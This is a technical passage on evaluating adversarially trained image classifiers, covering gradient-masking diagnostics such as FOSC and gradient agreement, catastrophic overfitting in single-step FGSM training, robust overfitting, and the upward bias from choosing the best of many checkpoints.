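A developer can look for signs of masking with the gradients that PGD already computes. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, proposed a measure called the first-order stationary condition, or FOSC. Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss at the attacked image. For an $\ell_\infty$ budget,

$$c(\delta) = \max_{\|\delta'\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\langle\delta'-\delta,\,g\rangle = \epsilon\,\|g\|_1-\langle\delta,\,g\rangle.$$

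The angle brackets mean multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. $c(\delta)$ would be the largest further increase in loss the attacker could achieve within the budget if the loss had the same gradient $g$ everywhere.

Each pixel value $j$ contributes $\epsilon|g_j|-\delta_j g_j$ to the total. Suppose the budget is 8 and three pixel values have gradients of 0.02, −0.01 and 0.005. If the attack has changed them by +8, −8 and −8, the first two have moved as far as they can in the direction that raises the loss, so they contribute nothing. The third has moved to the wrong edge of the budget, so it contributes $8\times0.005+8\times0.005=0.08$, which is about how much the loss would rise if its change went from −8 to +8.

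A value near zero means the attack has reached a point where following the gradient no longer raises the loss. A high value means it stopped while following the gradient could still raise the loss. This happens when the attack has too few steps or when the loss surface is jagged and the gradient keeps changing direction.

Wang and colleagues tested FOSC on a CIFAR-10 network trained with ordinary adversarial training. They attacked the test images with PGD-10 and divided the results into 20 groups by FOSC value, from 0 to 0.1. As FOSC decreased, the loss rose and the model's accuracy fell, both roughly linearly. On 20 individual images, FOSC fell steadily towards zero as PGD took more steps, while the final losses varied widely. A low loss may only mean that the image is hard to attack, so FOSC is a better guide to whether the attack's search has finished.

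The measure can be badly misleading when the gradient is zero, because $c(\delta)$ is then zero too, which looks like a perfect result. The model of Atzmon and colleagues would therefore pass the test on most images, even though PGD had not moved from its starting point. Developers should also check the size of the gradient.

FOSC also depends on the scale of the loss, so it is hard to compare across models. Dividing FOSC by $\epsilon\|g\|_1$ removes this effect. The result is 0 if every pixel value is at the best edge of the budget, 2 if every one is at the worst, and about 1 if the perturbation is unrelated to the gradient. When the gradient is exactly zero, the division is impossible, so the program can flag those images instead of counting them as successes.

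A fixed threshold needs care even within one run. In ordinary adversarial training, Wang and colleagues found much lower values at epoch 10 than at epochs 60 and 100. Some increase is normal, so a useful threshold has to come from healthy runs at a similar stage of training.

### Agreement between gradients

Another measure looks at the direction of the gradients during the attack. If $g_t$ is the gradient at step $t$, the cosine similarity between successive steps is

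$$s_t = \frac{\langle g_t,\,g_{t+1}\rangle}{\|g_t\|_2\,\|g_{t+1}\|_2}.$$

The cosine similarity between two gradients is 1 if they point in the same direction and −1 if they point in opposite directions. For images of CIFAR-10 size, two unrelated directions usually have a similarity within about 0.04 of zero. Values near zero over many steps therefore mean each step gives the attack almost no information about where to go next.

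Li and colleagues used FOSC and how well gradients agreed between steps to trace the failures of TRADES to gradient masking. Both measures add little computing time because the attack already calculates most of the gradients they need.

*Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) proposes related measures. It adds small random noise to an image and measures how much the gradient changes in size and direction. It also tracks the gradient's size during the attack, which helps to distinguish vanishing gradients from ones that keep changing direction. Earlier, *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and Sotgiu, 2021) combined six automatically detected signs of a failed attack, each with a suggested fix, and tested them on more than 15 models from three application areas.

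A further test compares the gradient with actual changes in the loss. For a direction $v$ and a small distance $\eta$, the two quantities

$$\langle v,\,\nabla_x L(x)\rangle \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{L(x+\eta v)-L(x-\eta v)}{2\eta}$$

should be nearly equal if the gradient is a good guide over that distance. On the rippled loss above, with $\eta=0.1$, the right-hand quantity always lies between 0.9 and 1.1, while the gradient lies anywhere between −9 and 11. But with a distance much smaller than one ripple, the two would agree almost perfectly and the test would miss the problem.

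*DRIFT* (2025) used this test to argue that a defence for ImageNet classifiers did not mask its gradients. The researchers tried ten random directions per image at distances of 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001, and found mostly small differences. But these are total distances, spread over about 150,000 pixel values. If the values run from 0 to 1, even the largest distance changes a typical value by less than a hundredth of one step on the 0 to 255 scale. A PGD step of 2/255 is about 300 times larger. The result shows that the gradients are locally correct and not zero, but it can't rule out ripples at the scale of an attack's steps.

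### Comparing attacks with each other

Some results are impossible, or at least suspicious, if the attacks work properly. A larger budget allows every perturbation that a smaller one allows, so true robust accuracy cannot rise with the budget. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, accuracy under APGD did rise with the budget on one network, a sign that the attack was failing. A one-step attack should also not beat an attack with many steps. *Your Classifier Can Do More* (2025) reports both comparisons for a new defence, along with a check that averaging gradients over random noise does not weaken the defence. These tests take little compute. Failing one is good evidence of masking, but passing them is weaker evidence against it, because several attacks may fail for the same reason.

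A black-box attack that beats a white-box attack is another warning sign. *Square Attack* (2019) introduced a random search that masking does not affect. Croce and Hein's main CIFAR-10 results cover 28 models with a budget of 8/255 or 0.031. On nine of them, APGD-CE gave a robust accuracy more than ten points above AutoAttack's. Square Attack beat APGD-CE on seven of these nine and on none of the other 19.

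Comparing Square Attack with APGD-CE missed two models whose robustness APGD-CE badly overestimated. A model by Kim and Wang had a robust accuracy of 56.64% under APGD-CE and 61.30% under Square Attack, but only 34.22% under AutoAttack. For a second model by Wang and Zhang, robust accuracy was almost 30 points lower under AutoAttack than under APGD-CE. On the survey's ordinary CIFAR-10 models, robust accuracy was about four to nine points higher under Square Attack than under APGD-CE, so gradient masking has to be strong before Square Attack gives the lower figure.

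Changing the loss would have caught all nine models. On each, the untargeted DLR attack gave a robust accuracy at least eight points lower than APGD-CE did. On the other models for which the survey lists both attacks, it was at most 3.6 points lower. This separation is encouraging, but it comes from looking at the results afterwards, and the DLR attack had five runs per image instead of one. Some newer models without this problem also lose four to five points when the loss changes, so a drop of that size doesn't reliably indicate the problem.

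The black-box comparison works less well elsewhere. On handwritten digits, Square Attack beat APGD-CE on all nine models in the survey, though on several by only two or three points. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* warns that black-box attacks can also be weak against randomised ensembles, which combine several models at random. Both kinds of attack may fail on the same ensemble.

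### The noise remedy

Li and colleagues noticed that some unstable runs recovered on their own later in training. This suggested that a small disturbance might be enough to move a model out of the masked state. Their remedy is to monitor FOSC during training and add Gaussian noise to the training images whenever it exceeds a threshold.

With this remedy, the gap between PGD-10 and AutoAttack was 4.5 points, close to the 4.3 points in regular runs and far below the 14.7 in unstable ones. This is possibly because noise moves each image slightly along the loss surface, so a model whose output depends on narrow ripples no longer gets a low loss.

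A normal gap means PGD-10 has become about as reliable as usual. It does not by itself mean the model is as robust as one from a regular run, because the gap can also shrink when the PGD-10 figure falls. The remedy also needs a suitable threshold, and the best value may change with the dataset, the network and the scale of the loss. The remedy would not help a model whose gradients have vanished, since FOSC would stay low.

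Developers have other options, each with a drawback. They can discard an unstable run and start again, but if 70% of runs are unstable, they will need more than three runs on average to get a stable one. They can raise $\beta$. In the CIFAR-10 results of *ExGrad* (2026), raising it from 3 to 9 increased PGD-20 accuracy from 50.23% to 53.12% but lowered accuracy on ordinary images from 84.94% to 82.40%. Developers can also use larger batches, which need more memory, or a lower learning rate, which can slow training.

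No independent group appears to have repeated the TRADES experiments. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, cites the study's diagnosis and remedy without testing either. It describes work on gradient masking as still evolving and says no single procedure yet covers deterministic and randomized models, multimodal systems and agents. *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (2021) found almost the opposite pattern when it trained models on images with random labels. TRADES learned the labels, while ordinary adversarial training failed because its gradients were unstable. Both results can be true, because the unstable gradients were the ones used to update the weights, not the ones an attacker follows.

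### What the path of an attack can reveal

*Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) tests whether measures similar to FOSC and gradient agreement, which can expose a failed attack, can also show how robust a model is. The tests used Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothes in ten classes. Durgule trained three copies of a small network, one on ordinary images and two with PGD-20, using budgets of 0.1 and 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. He then recorded every step of PGD-20 against each model on 3,000 images that the model classified correctly without an attack.

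| Training | No attack | PGD-20, budget 0.1 | PGD-20, budget 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 91.61% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Budget 0.1 | 86.02% | 72.98% | 8.35% |
| Budget 0.2 | 84.43% | 75.26% | 68.24% |

The average loss rose similarly on the two adversarially trained models, ending at 0.388 on one and 0.440 on the other. Durgule concludes that loss curves measure robustness poorly, because the two models differ by almost 60 points. But that difference is at a budget of 0.2, and he recorded the loss curves at a budget of 0.1, where the models are only 2.3 points apart and should have similar curves. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about whether loss curves can detect a large difference in robustness.

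His result for gradient agreement is more useful. At the first step, the average cosine similarity was 0.76 for the model trained with the smaller budget and 0.20 for the one trained with the larger budget, yet the latter was slightly more robust under PGD-20. Low agreement at the start of an attack therefore doesn't by itself show that a model is weak. Agreement rose in later steps, which suggests that the attack eventually found a consistent direction.

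A jagged loss surface also produces low agreement, so PGD-20 may have overestimated the second model's robustness. Durgule used three random starts to measure the robust accuracies but did not run AutoAttack or any gradient-free attack, so his experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

He found that the models differed most clearly in the number of steps before an image was misclassified. This is partly true by definition, because the images that survive all 20 steps are largely those that count as robust under PGD-20. An attack that fails because of gradient masking would make images look just as resistant.

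A quick check can also favour the wrong model for reasons other than masking. *ExGrad* describes a variant of adversarial training in which a setting called the radius limits how far the method may change the usual training gradient. On CIFAR-10 with a small WideResNet, a radius of 0.8 gave higher AutoAttack accuracy than AWP, an established method. Raising the radius to 1.0 improved accuracy under PGD-20 and APGD-CE but lowered it under the targeted attack. At 1.2, PGD-20 accuracy reached 59.23%, while AutoAttack accuracy fell further. A developer who tuned the radius with PGD-20 would have chosen the least robust of the three settings. On CIFAR-100, by contrast, raising the radius from 0.8 to 1.0 improved accuracy under all the attacks, so tuning with PGD-20 would have led to the more robust of those two settings.

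## Single-step training, where the check must be stronger than the training attack

In the unstable TRADES runs, a ten-step training attack stopped working partway through training. This happens far more often with a one-step attack. A fairly robust model can lose all its robustness within one epoch, while its accuracy under the training attack rises. Wong and colleagues named this catastrophic overfitting. A check that repeats the training attack will miss it, so the check needs more steps than the training attack.

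### What one step saves

PGD-7 training takes eight gradient computations per batch, seven for the attack and one for the weight update. FGSM training takes two, twice as many as ordinary training. On CIFAR-10, Wong and colleagues measured 105 seconds per epoch for PGD-7 and 25 for FGSM. FGSM needed more epochs than PGD-7 to reach 45% robust accuracy (15 versus 10), but less total time (6.3 minutes versus 17.5).

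The time saving is similar in longer runs. Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, trained more than twenty fast methods with the same network and settings for 100 epochs. Plain FGSM training took 33 minutes on CIFAR-10, and PGD training took almost two hours.

### How a model learns to defeat a single step

FGSM moves each pixel value by the full budget unless its gradient is exactly zero, so the model never trains on smaller changes. An update can then lower the training loss just by bending the loss surface so that the one point FGSM reaches is harmless.

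Suppose the loss along the attack's direction is $L(t)=t(1-t)$, where $t=0$ is the original image and $t=1$ is the edge of the budget. The slope at the start is positive, so FGSM steps to $t=1$, where the loss is zero again. An attack with steps of 0.25 stops at $t=0.5$, where the loss is highest.

Real models that have collapsed show the same pattern. Wong and colleagues attacked one with PGD and found that the changes tended to lie between zero and the edge of the budget, rather than near the edge as on a robust model. In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) varied the size of the FGSM step on a collapsed model trained with a budget of 8/255. Accuracy dropped sharply with a step of 2/255 but stayed high at 6/255, whereas the larger step should do more damage to a sound model.

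### What the curves show at the collapse

Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM. Robust accuracy under PGD-10 on validation images fell from 45% to 0.5% in one epoch. Pan then repeated the training and saved the weights every 100 batches, about four times per epoch. These are the measurements on either side of the collapse:

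| Measurement | Last healthy copy | 100 batches later |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without an attack | 73% | 80% |
| Accuracy under PGD-10 | 44% | 11% |
| Cosine similarity between the FGSM and PGD-10 directions | 0.82 | 0.00 |

Accuracy under FGSM also rose. Teymourian and colleagues note that it can exceed accuracy on the original images, because some attacked images have become easier to classify. Accuracy on the original images probably rises because the training attack no longer does any harm, so the model is in effect training on ordinary images. A developer who looked only at these two accuracy curves would think training was going well.

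The training loss doesn't reveal the collapse either. Pan moved the weights in a straight line from a running average of recent weights to the collapsed weights, and repeated the training attack at each point. The training loss varied by no more than 7.5%, while accuracy under PGD-10 fell by 69% to 77% in relative terms. Minimizing the training loss therefore does little to move the weights back.

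Some multi-step attacks fail to expose the problem. Under PGD-3 with steps of 2/255, the accuracy of Pan's model rose to 86% as its accuracy under PGD-10 collapsed. Three such steps from the original image can change a pixel value by at most 6/255. They may have ended in a harmless region like the one Teymourian and colleagues found at that distance in a different model.

### Stopping on one batch of training images

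Wong and colleagues measured accuracy under a PGD-5 attack on one batch of 128 training images and stopped training when it suddenly dropped. The table shows how much robust accuracy this recovered on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255. The figures are averages over three runs. The robust accuracies come from a much heavier attack on the finished models, with 50 steps from each of ten random starts.

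| Training attack | No attack | Robust accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the original image | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12.4 min |
| The same, stopped early | 71.14% | 38.86% | 7.9 min |
| Random start, step of 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12.1 min |
| The same, stopped early | 70.93% | 40.38% | 8.8 min |
| Random start, step of 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12.2 min |
| PGD-7 | 82.46% | 50.69% | 68.8 min |

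Early stopping recovered 39 to 40 points of robust accuracy, but the models were less accurate than those from runs that never collapsed. Judging by the training times, the early-stopped runs ended after about 19 and 22 of the 30 planned epochs, when the learning rate was still more than half its maximum. They therefore missed the final phase of small updates, which usually improves accuracy.

One batch is enough to detect a fall in accuracy from about 40% to zero. If the program stops training whenever the check gives less than 20%, a model with a true accuracy of 40% would cause a false alarm in fewer than one check in 100,000.

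A check at the end of an epoch detects a collapse only after it has happened. To recover, the developers need a copy of the weights from before the collapse.

### Catching the collapse earlier

The steepest part of the collapse in Pan's runs lasted about 75 batches, a fifth of an epoch, so any warning has to come from measurements within the epoch. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that before the collapse, the training attack already lowers the loss on a few images instead of raising it, which is one warning sign.

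Teymourian and colleagues propose PertAlign, the cosine similarity between the loss gradients at the attack's starting point and at the attacked image. A low value means the loss surface bends sharply over the length of the step. Training already computes the first gradient for the attack and nearly all of the second for the weight update, so PertAlign adds almost no computation. In one FGSM run, it began to fall at batch 3,775, about 50 batches before the accuracies under FGSM and PGD visibly separated. The share of images whose loss fell under attack changed later than PertAlign did.

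Pan got an earlier warning by comparing the direction of the training attack with that of PGD. Their cosine similarity fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200 to 300 batches before the collapse. This comparison takes more compute because it requires a separate PGD attack. Statistics computed once per epoch gave a warning in only 3 of 11 collapsed runs.

Another approach is to repair the weights after the first abnormal epoch. Pan keeps a running average of the weights, which changes more slowly than the weights do. After each epoch, the program runs PGD-10 on 1,000 validation images. If robust accuracy is more than 8 points below its best value so far, the program replaces the weights with their average and continues training.

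This needs a much more precise check than the one that stops a run at zero. Over 600 healthy epochs, accuracy never fell more than 6.5 points below its best, while the first abnormal epoch of every collapse was at least 9.6 points below. In one run, a threshold of 8 points led to a final AutoAttack accuracy of 50.61%. A threshold of 10 points was triggered one epoch later, when the collapse had already affected the average, and the final accuracy was 7.94%. With only 128 images, sampling error could easily make a harmless dip of six points look like one of nine.

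The repair works only if the averaged weights are still robust. It failed for plain FGSM training, where the averaged weights also gradually lost robustness, so Pan combined it with a loss that keeps the model's outputs similar for original and attacked images. Four CIFAR-10 runs with this method finished without collapsing, but Pan points out that so few runs can't rule out a failure rate as high as 53%.

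Batch normalisation's stored means and variances must match the averaged weights being checked, or accuracy can drop to the level of random guessing. Pan recalculated these statistics on 4,096 training images before each measurement.

### Random starts, GradAlign and N-FGSM

Another remedy, from Wong and colleagues, tries to prevent the collapse by starting the single step from a random point within the budget, so the model also trains on changes smaller than the maximum. Their best step size was 10/255. With a step of 16/255, every pixel value reaches the edge of the budget from any starting point, and the model collapses as it does without a random start.

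GradAlign, by Andriushchenko and Flammarion, penalizes differences in direction between the gradients at two nearby points within the budget. This keeps the loss surface close to linear, so one step remains a good attack. N-FGSM samples its starting noise from a range wider than the budget and doesn't clip the result, so the training images can lie outside the budget.

Pan and Yao compared these methods on CIFAR-10, with three runs each. For every run they tested the checkpoint with the highest PGD-10 accuracy on 1,000 validation images, and they averaged the weights in every row below:

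| Training method | No attack | PGD-10 | PGD-50 | AutoAttack | Gap between PGD-10 and AutoAttack | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain FGSM | 69.17% | 42.99% | 42.49% | 37.28% | 5.7 | 33 min |
| FGSM with a random start | 77.66% | 49.15% | 48.27% | 43.09% | 6.1 | 32 min |
| N-FGSM | 78.59% | 53.64% | 53.07% | 47.77% | 5.9 | 32 min |
| GradAlign | 79.39% | 53.57% | 52.87% | 47.99% | 5.6 | 94 min |
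| ELLE | 77.78% | 50.74% | 47.19% | 32.46% | 18.3 | 49 min |
| PGD | 82.36% | 55.05% | 54.17% | 50.49% | 4.6 | 117 min |

N-FGSM is almost as robust as GradAlign and takes a third of the time. Plain FGSM still has 37% robust accuracy, but only because of weight averaging and the choice of checkpoint. The final weights of such a run would have almost no robust accuracy.

For most of these methods, the evaluation gap is close to the usual five to seven points. ELLE, which also encourages a locally linear loss, is the exception. Single-step training doesn't by itself make PGD-10 less accurate, as long as the tested model has not collapsed.

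### PGD-50-10 and the robustness that remains

A check that detects a collapse doesn't give a good estimate of the robustness that remains. For their final results, Wong and colleagues used a heavier attack, PGD-50-10, which takes 50 steps from each of ten starts. With a budget of 8/255, they used a step size of 2/255. Andriushchenko and Flammarion also used 50 steps and ten starts, and the attack became a common final test for single-step training.

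PGD-50-10 reliably detects an ordinary collapse, but its restarts add little to the measurement. On ImageNet with a budget of 2/255, going from one start to ten lowered the robust accuracy of Wong and colleagues' model from 43.46% to 43.43%. All ten runs maximise cross-entropy, so they share the weakness of that loss. In Croce and Hein's survey, the best CIFAR-10 model's robust accuracy was almost three points lower under AutoAttack than it had been under PGD-50-10.

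### The $\ell_p$-norm study

Mehouachi and Jabari (2025), in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, change the shape of the training step instead of adding noise. FGSM changes a pixel value by the full budget even when its gradient is tiny. Their step depends on the size of the gradient $g$:

$$\delta_i = \epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}(g_i)\left(\frac{|g_i|}{\|g\|_q}\right)^{q-1},\qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1$$

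With a very large $p$ this attack is FGSM, and with $p=2$ it changes each pixel value in proportion to its gradient. If one pixel value has a hundredth of the gradient of another, its change is 74% as large with $p=16$ and 86% as large with $p=32$. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, fixed values of $p$ from 32 upwards eventually led to a collapse, while low values prevented it but gave less robustness.

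They therefore choose $p$ separately for each image, partly from the participation ratio $(\|g\|_1/\|g\|_2)^2$. The ratio is roughly the number of pixel values that carry the gradient, and ranges from 1 to 3,072 on CIFAR-10. It fell sharply when plain FGSM training collapsed. The method lowers $p$ when the ratio is low.

Lowering $p$ also makes the whole perturbation smaller. With $p=16$ and equal gradients everywhere, each pixel value would change by about 5/255 instead of 8/255. Part of the added stability may therefore come from training on a weaker attack.

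Mehouachi and Jabari tested the method on CIFAR-10 with a WideResNet-28-10 and a budget of 8/255. They report AutoAttack and PGD-50-10 in separate tables:

| Training method | No attack (AutoAttack table) | AutoAttack | No attack (PGD table) | PGD-50-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain FGSM | 84.89% | 0.00% | – | – |
| FGSM with a random start | 80.14% | 35.77% | 83.61% | 0.00% |
| N-FGSM | 74.73% | 41.65% | 81.64% | 49.51% |
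| $\ell_p$ method | 79.81% | 42.43% | 81.67% | 51.31% |

Plain FGSM training gave the highest accuracy on ordinary images but no robustness. The $\ell_p$ method had 51.31% robust accuracy under PGD-50-10 in one table and 42.43% under AutoAttack in another, but the accuracies without an attack show that the two tables cover different models. The 8.9-point difference therefore does not measure the gap between the two attacks on the same model. For training with a random start, the models had collapsed in only one of the tables.

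A later revision of the study gives results for the same models under both PGD and AutoAttack, using the code and settings of Pan and Yao. The $\ell_p$ method had 52.84% robust accuracy under PGD-10, 51.97% under PGD-50 and 46.77% under AutoAttack. The 6.1-point gap between PGD-10 and AutoAttack was about the same as for the other methods. Here the $\ell_p$ method's robust accuracy under AutoAttack was one point lower than N-FGSM's, although it had been slightly higher on the WideResNet.

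### Late collapses

A method that survives a short run may still collapse in a longer one. Mehouachi and Jabari trained their WideResNet for 200 epochs on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 without a collapse, but in the later tests with a ResNet-18, the same method collapsed late in a 100-epoch run on CIFAR-100. That run used the setting that worked best on CIFAR-10, and they advise a more cautious one for CIFAR-100. The validation check had selected a checkpoint from before the collapse, so the collapse doesn't affect the reported accuracy.

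A collapse can reduce the final accuracy even when the developers keep an earlier checkpoint. Mehouachi and Jabari also trained three models with FGSM, noisy starts and a penalty on differences between the model's outputs. In one run, validation accuracy under PGD-10 fell from 47% to 16% at epoch 37. The best checkpoint, from epoch 33, had 39.21% accuracy under AutoAttack. The other two runs completed training and averaged 49.34%.

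Averaging the weights can delay the visible collapse. Pan examined 11 collapsed CIFAR-10 runs from the benchmark. In four of them, the averaged weights collapsed 6 to 24 epochs after the weights being trained, and in the other seven the averaged weights did not collapse. A developer who checks only the averaged weights may therefore see good robustness results for many epochs after the weights being trained have lost their robustness.

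### Collapses that PGD-10 misses

The ELLE results show a more worrying failure. The three runs had an average AutoAttack accuracy of 32.46%, with a standard deviation of 25.27 points. These figures are possible only if two runs were near the usual level and the third was at about 3%. But accuracy under PGD-10 varied so little that no run can have been below 46%, and under PGD-50 none can have been much below 37%. PGD-10, which Pan and Yao had used to choose the collapsed model's checkpoint, therefore overestimated that model's robust accuracy by more than 40 points.

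Pan reports similar cases. One collapsed checkpoint had 43.2% robust accuracy under PGD-10 on validation images but 7.5% under AutoAttack. The directions of the training attack and PGD were nearly orthogonal (cosine similarity 0.055), so comparing them would have exposed the problem.

In another run that comparison also looked normal, with a similarity of 0.854 and validation accuracy of 59.2% under PGD-10. But accuracy on test images was 25.6% under PGD-50 and 7.6% under AutoAttack. Pan attributes this to the model memorising the validation distribution, which is hard to accept without more evidence because the model did not train on the validation images. The PGD-10 and PGD-50 results also differ in both the images and the number of steps, so gradient masking that a longer attack partly overcomes could explain some of the gap.

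Developers of a new single-step method therefore need to check it occasionally with a different loss and more steps than the training attack uses. Running APGD-CE and APGD-T on 100 images would take about 14 seconds on the PreActResNet-18 that Melis and colleagues timed. A sample this small has a standard error of about five points at 50% robust accuracy, but it would easily separate a model at 47% from one at 3%.

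## Training points, test points and the choice of checkpoint

A quick check on training images is enough to detect a collapse in single-step training. It misses a slower problem in multi-step training, where the model keeps getting better at resisting attacks on its training images while it gets worse on new ones. Developers therefore also need to run the check on images outside the training set, to notice this decline and to decide which checkpoint to keep.

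### Reading the two curves together

Suppose the program runs the same attack after every epoch on a fixed set of training images and a fixed set of test images, without augmentation. The difference between the two results is the robust generalisation gap:

$$G_A = R_A(\text{training points}) - R_A(\text{test points})$$

This gap compares two sets of images under one attack, while the evaluation gap compares two attacks on one set of images. The two curves can follow several patterns:

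| Training points | Test points | Usual meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Underfitting |
| Rising | Rising | Training still helps |
| Rising | Falling | Robust overfitting |
| Sudden fall to near zero | Sudden fall to near zero | Catastrophic overfitting |

(In practice, validation points should take the place of test points until training is over.)

An underfitted model has not learned to resist the attack even on the images it trains on. It may need more epochs, a larger network or weaker regularisation (constraints that stop a model from fitting its training data too closely). Robust overfitting calls for nearly the opposite, such as stopping earlier, regularising more or finding more training images. A developer who sees only low accuracy under attack on test images cannot tell which problem the model has.

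In *Alleviating Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training With Consistency Regularization*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and tracked the robust generalisation gap over 200 epochs, using PGD-10 to attack both training and test images. The gap stayed close to zero for the first 100 epochs, then began to grow after they cut the learning rate to a tenth of its value. It reached 42 percentage points at the last checkpoint, and 69 points in the same experiment on CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-100 model must therefore have withstood PGD-10 on at least 69% of its training images, although no checkpoint withstood it on more than 29% of test images.

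The gap helps to diagnose a problem, but developers should compare models by their robust accuracy on new images, since a model with no robustness at all would have a gap of zero. Zhang and colleagues tried to shrink the gap by adding a penalty to the loss. The penalty compares the model's output for an attacked image with a second model's output for the original image. The second model's weights are a running average of the first one's. With the penalty applied from the first epoch, the final gap was 13.2 points and AutoAttack accuracy was 49.63%. With the penalty applied from epoch 100 onwards, both were higher, at 17.4 points and 50.75%.

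### How Rice and colleagues found robust overfitting

Networks trained in the ordinary way usually keep improving on test images, or at least don't get worse, however long they train. To test whether this also holds for adversarial training, Rice and colleagues trained more than 75 models on four datasets and let the runs continue well past the point of best robustness.

Their main CIFAR-10 experiment used a Wide ResNet, PGD-10 and a budget of 8/255. It ran for 200 epochs, with learning rate cuts at epochs 100 and 150. Robust accuracy peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first cut, then fell to an average of 48.6% over the last five epochs (reported as robust test errors of 43.2% and 51.4%). Meanwhile, the loss on attacked training images kept falling.

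The other datasets showed the same pattern under $\ell_\infty$ attacks:

| Dataset | Budget | Lowest robust test error | Average of last five epochs | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (photographs of house numbers) | 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% | 6.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% | 8.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% | 6.7 |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% | 22.8 |

The ImageNet figure is much less certain than the others. The researchers continued training a published model, and its error varied so much that the last five epochs had a standard deviation of almost nine points. Measuring the increase from the lowest point of such an unsteady curve also makes it look larger. With $\ell_2$ budgets, error on the three datasets of small images increased less, by between 1.2 and 5.7 points.

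In the main CIFAR-10 run, test error on ordinary images was 13.9% at the most robust checkpoint and 13.4% at the end of training, so a developer who chose between them by that error alone would have kept the less robust model.

Robust overfitting also occurred with other training methods. With TRADES, robust test error rose from 45.0% to 50.6%. With single-step training from a random start, it rose from 53.7% to 59.8%, even though the researchers had reduced the step size to prevent catastrophic overfitting. Robust overfitting can therefore occur without catastrophic overfitting.

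The timing of robust overfitting depends on the learning rate. On SVHN, it began before the first cut in the rate, probably because training started at 0.01, which the CIFAR-10 runs reached only after their first cut. At such a low rate, the updates may be small enough to fit individual training images. Rice and colleagues also tried four schedules that lowered the rate more gradually, but all four led to robust overfitting, and their best checkpoints were worse than the one from the abrupt schedule. Wider networks were more robust, but they too lost robustness between their best and last epochs.

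### Early stopping and its effect on comparisons

Early stopping means keeping the checkpoint with the best robust accuracy on held-out images. The program can still finish the training run after this accuracy starts to fall, because it saves a copy of the weights at each new high.

Rice and colleagues compared early stopping with other remedies on a smaller network, a PreAct ResNet-18. Early stopping gave a robust test error of 46.9%. Without it, the error at the end of training was 48.8% with a random square removed from the images, 49.1% with pairs of images blended, and 55.2% with the best setting of weight decay. The only clear improvement came from combining early stopping with 500,000 extra images labelled by an ordinary classifier, which gave an error of 40.2% at the best checkpoint.

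A short schedule can make the choice of checkpoint unnecessary. In one single-step run of 50 epochs, the learning rate rose and then fell steadily to zero, and the final error was 53.2%, slightly lower than that of the best checkpoint from the 200-epoch run. But the number of epochs has to be right, because too few leave the model underfitted and too many bring back robust overfitting.

Early stopping also changed how researchers should read earlier comparisons between training methods. Much of the apparently large advantage of TRADES over ordinary adversarial training on CIFAR-10 came from comparing an early checkpoint of TRADES with a late checkpoint of ordinary adversarial training. The TRADES paper reported a robust test error of 43.4%, measured at a checkpoint shortly after the first cut in the learning rate. With the same type of network and the same PGD-20 attack, the best checkpoint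 from ordinary adversarial training had an error of 42.3%.

In that comparison, Rice and colleagues chose their checkpoint by its score on the test images. To measure how much this inflates the result, they trained the PreAct ResNet-18 again with 1,000 training images set aside for validation. The checkpoint that did best on those images had a robust test error of 46.9%, and the lowest of any checkpoint was 46.7%, so choosing on the test images would have lowered the reported error by only 0.2 points. Part of that difference may be real, because choosing on the validation images may have given a slightly worse model. This check covers one run, and the effect can be larger when many checkpoints are nearly equal.

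### Why the highest of many checks is too high

Suppose two checkpoints both have a true robust accuracy of 50%, and a check of each gives either 48% or 52%, with equal probability. If the errors are independent, at least one check gives 52% in three cases out of four. The higher result is therefore 51% on average, although each check gives 50% on average.

The bias grows with the number of checks. If $K$ checkpoints are equally robust and each measurement has an independent error with standard deviation $\sigma$, the highest reading exceeds the true value by about

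$$\text{bias} \approx m_K\,\sigma$$

on average, where $m_K$ is the expected maximum of $K$ draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 0.56 for two draws, 1.54 for ten and 2.25 for fifty.

Testing all checkpoints on the same images reduces the bias from picking the highest score, because an easy or hard set of images shifts every score by about the same amount. The remaining bias comes from the part of the error that differs between checkpoints.

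As an example, take checkpoints near 50% robust accuracy, any two of which give different results on 10% of the images. With 1,000 images, the standard error of the difference between two checkpoints is 1.0 point, so the separate part of each one's error is $1.0/\sqrt2$, or about 0.7 points. These are the resulting biases in percentage points:

| Checkpoints compared | Separate samples of 1,000 | Same 1,000 images | Same 10,000 images |
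|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 2.4 | 1.1 | 0.3 |
| 50 | 3.6 | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| 200 | 4.3 | 1.9 | 0.6 |

A real run usually has less bias than the lower rows suggest, because few of its checkpoints are close to the best, with early ones underfitted and late ones overfitted. Neighbouring checkpoints also tend to disagree on fewer images, which reduces the separate part of the error. The 0.2-point difference that Rice and colleagues found with 10,000 test images is about what one would expect.

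The validation score of the chosen checkpoint has the same upward bias, and a stronger attack doesn't remove it. If developers choose a checkpoint by its PGD-10 accuracy on the test images and then run AutoAttack on the same images, the AutoAttack result will also tend to be somewhat too high, because the chosen checkpoint probably did unusually well on those images.

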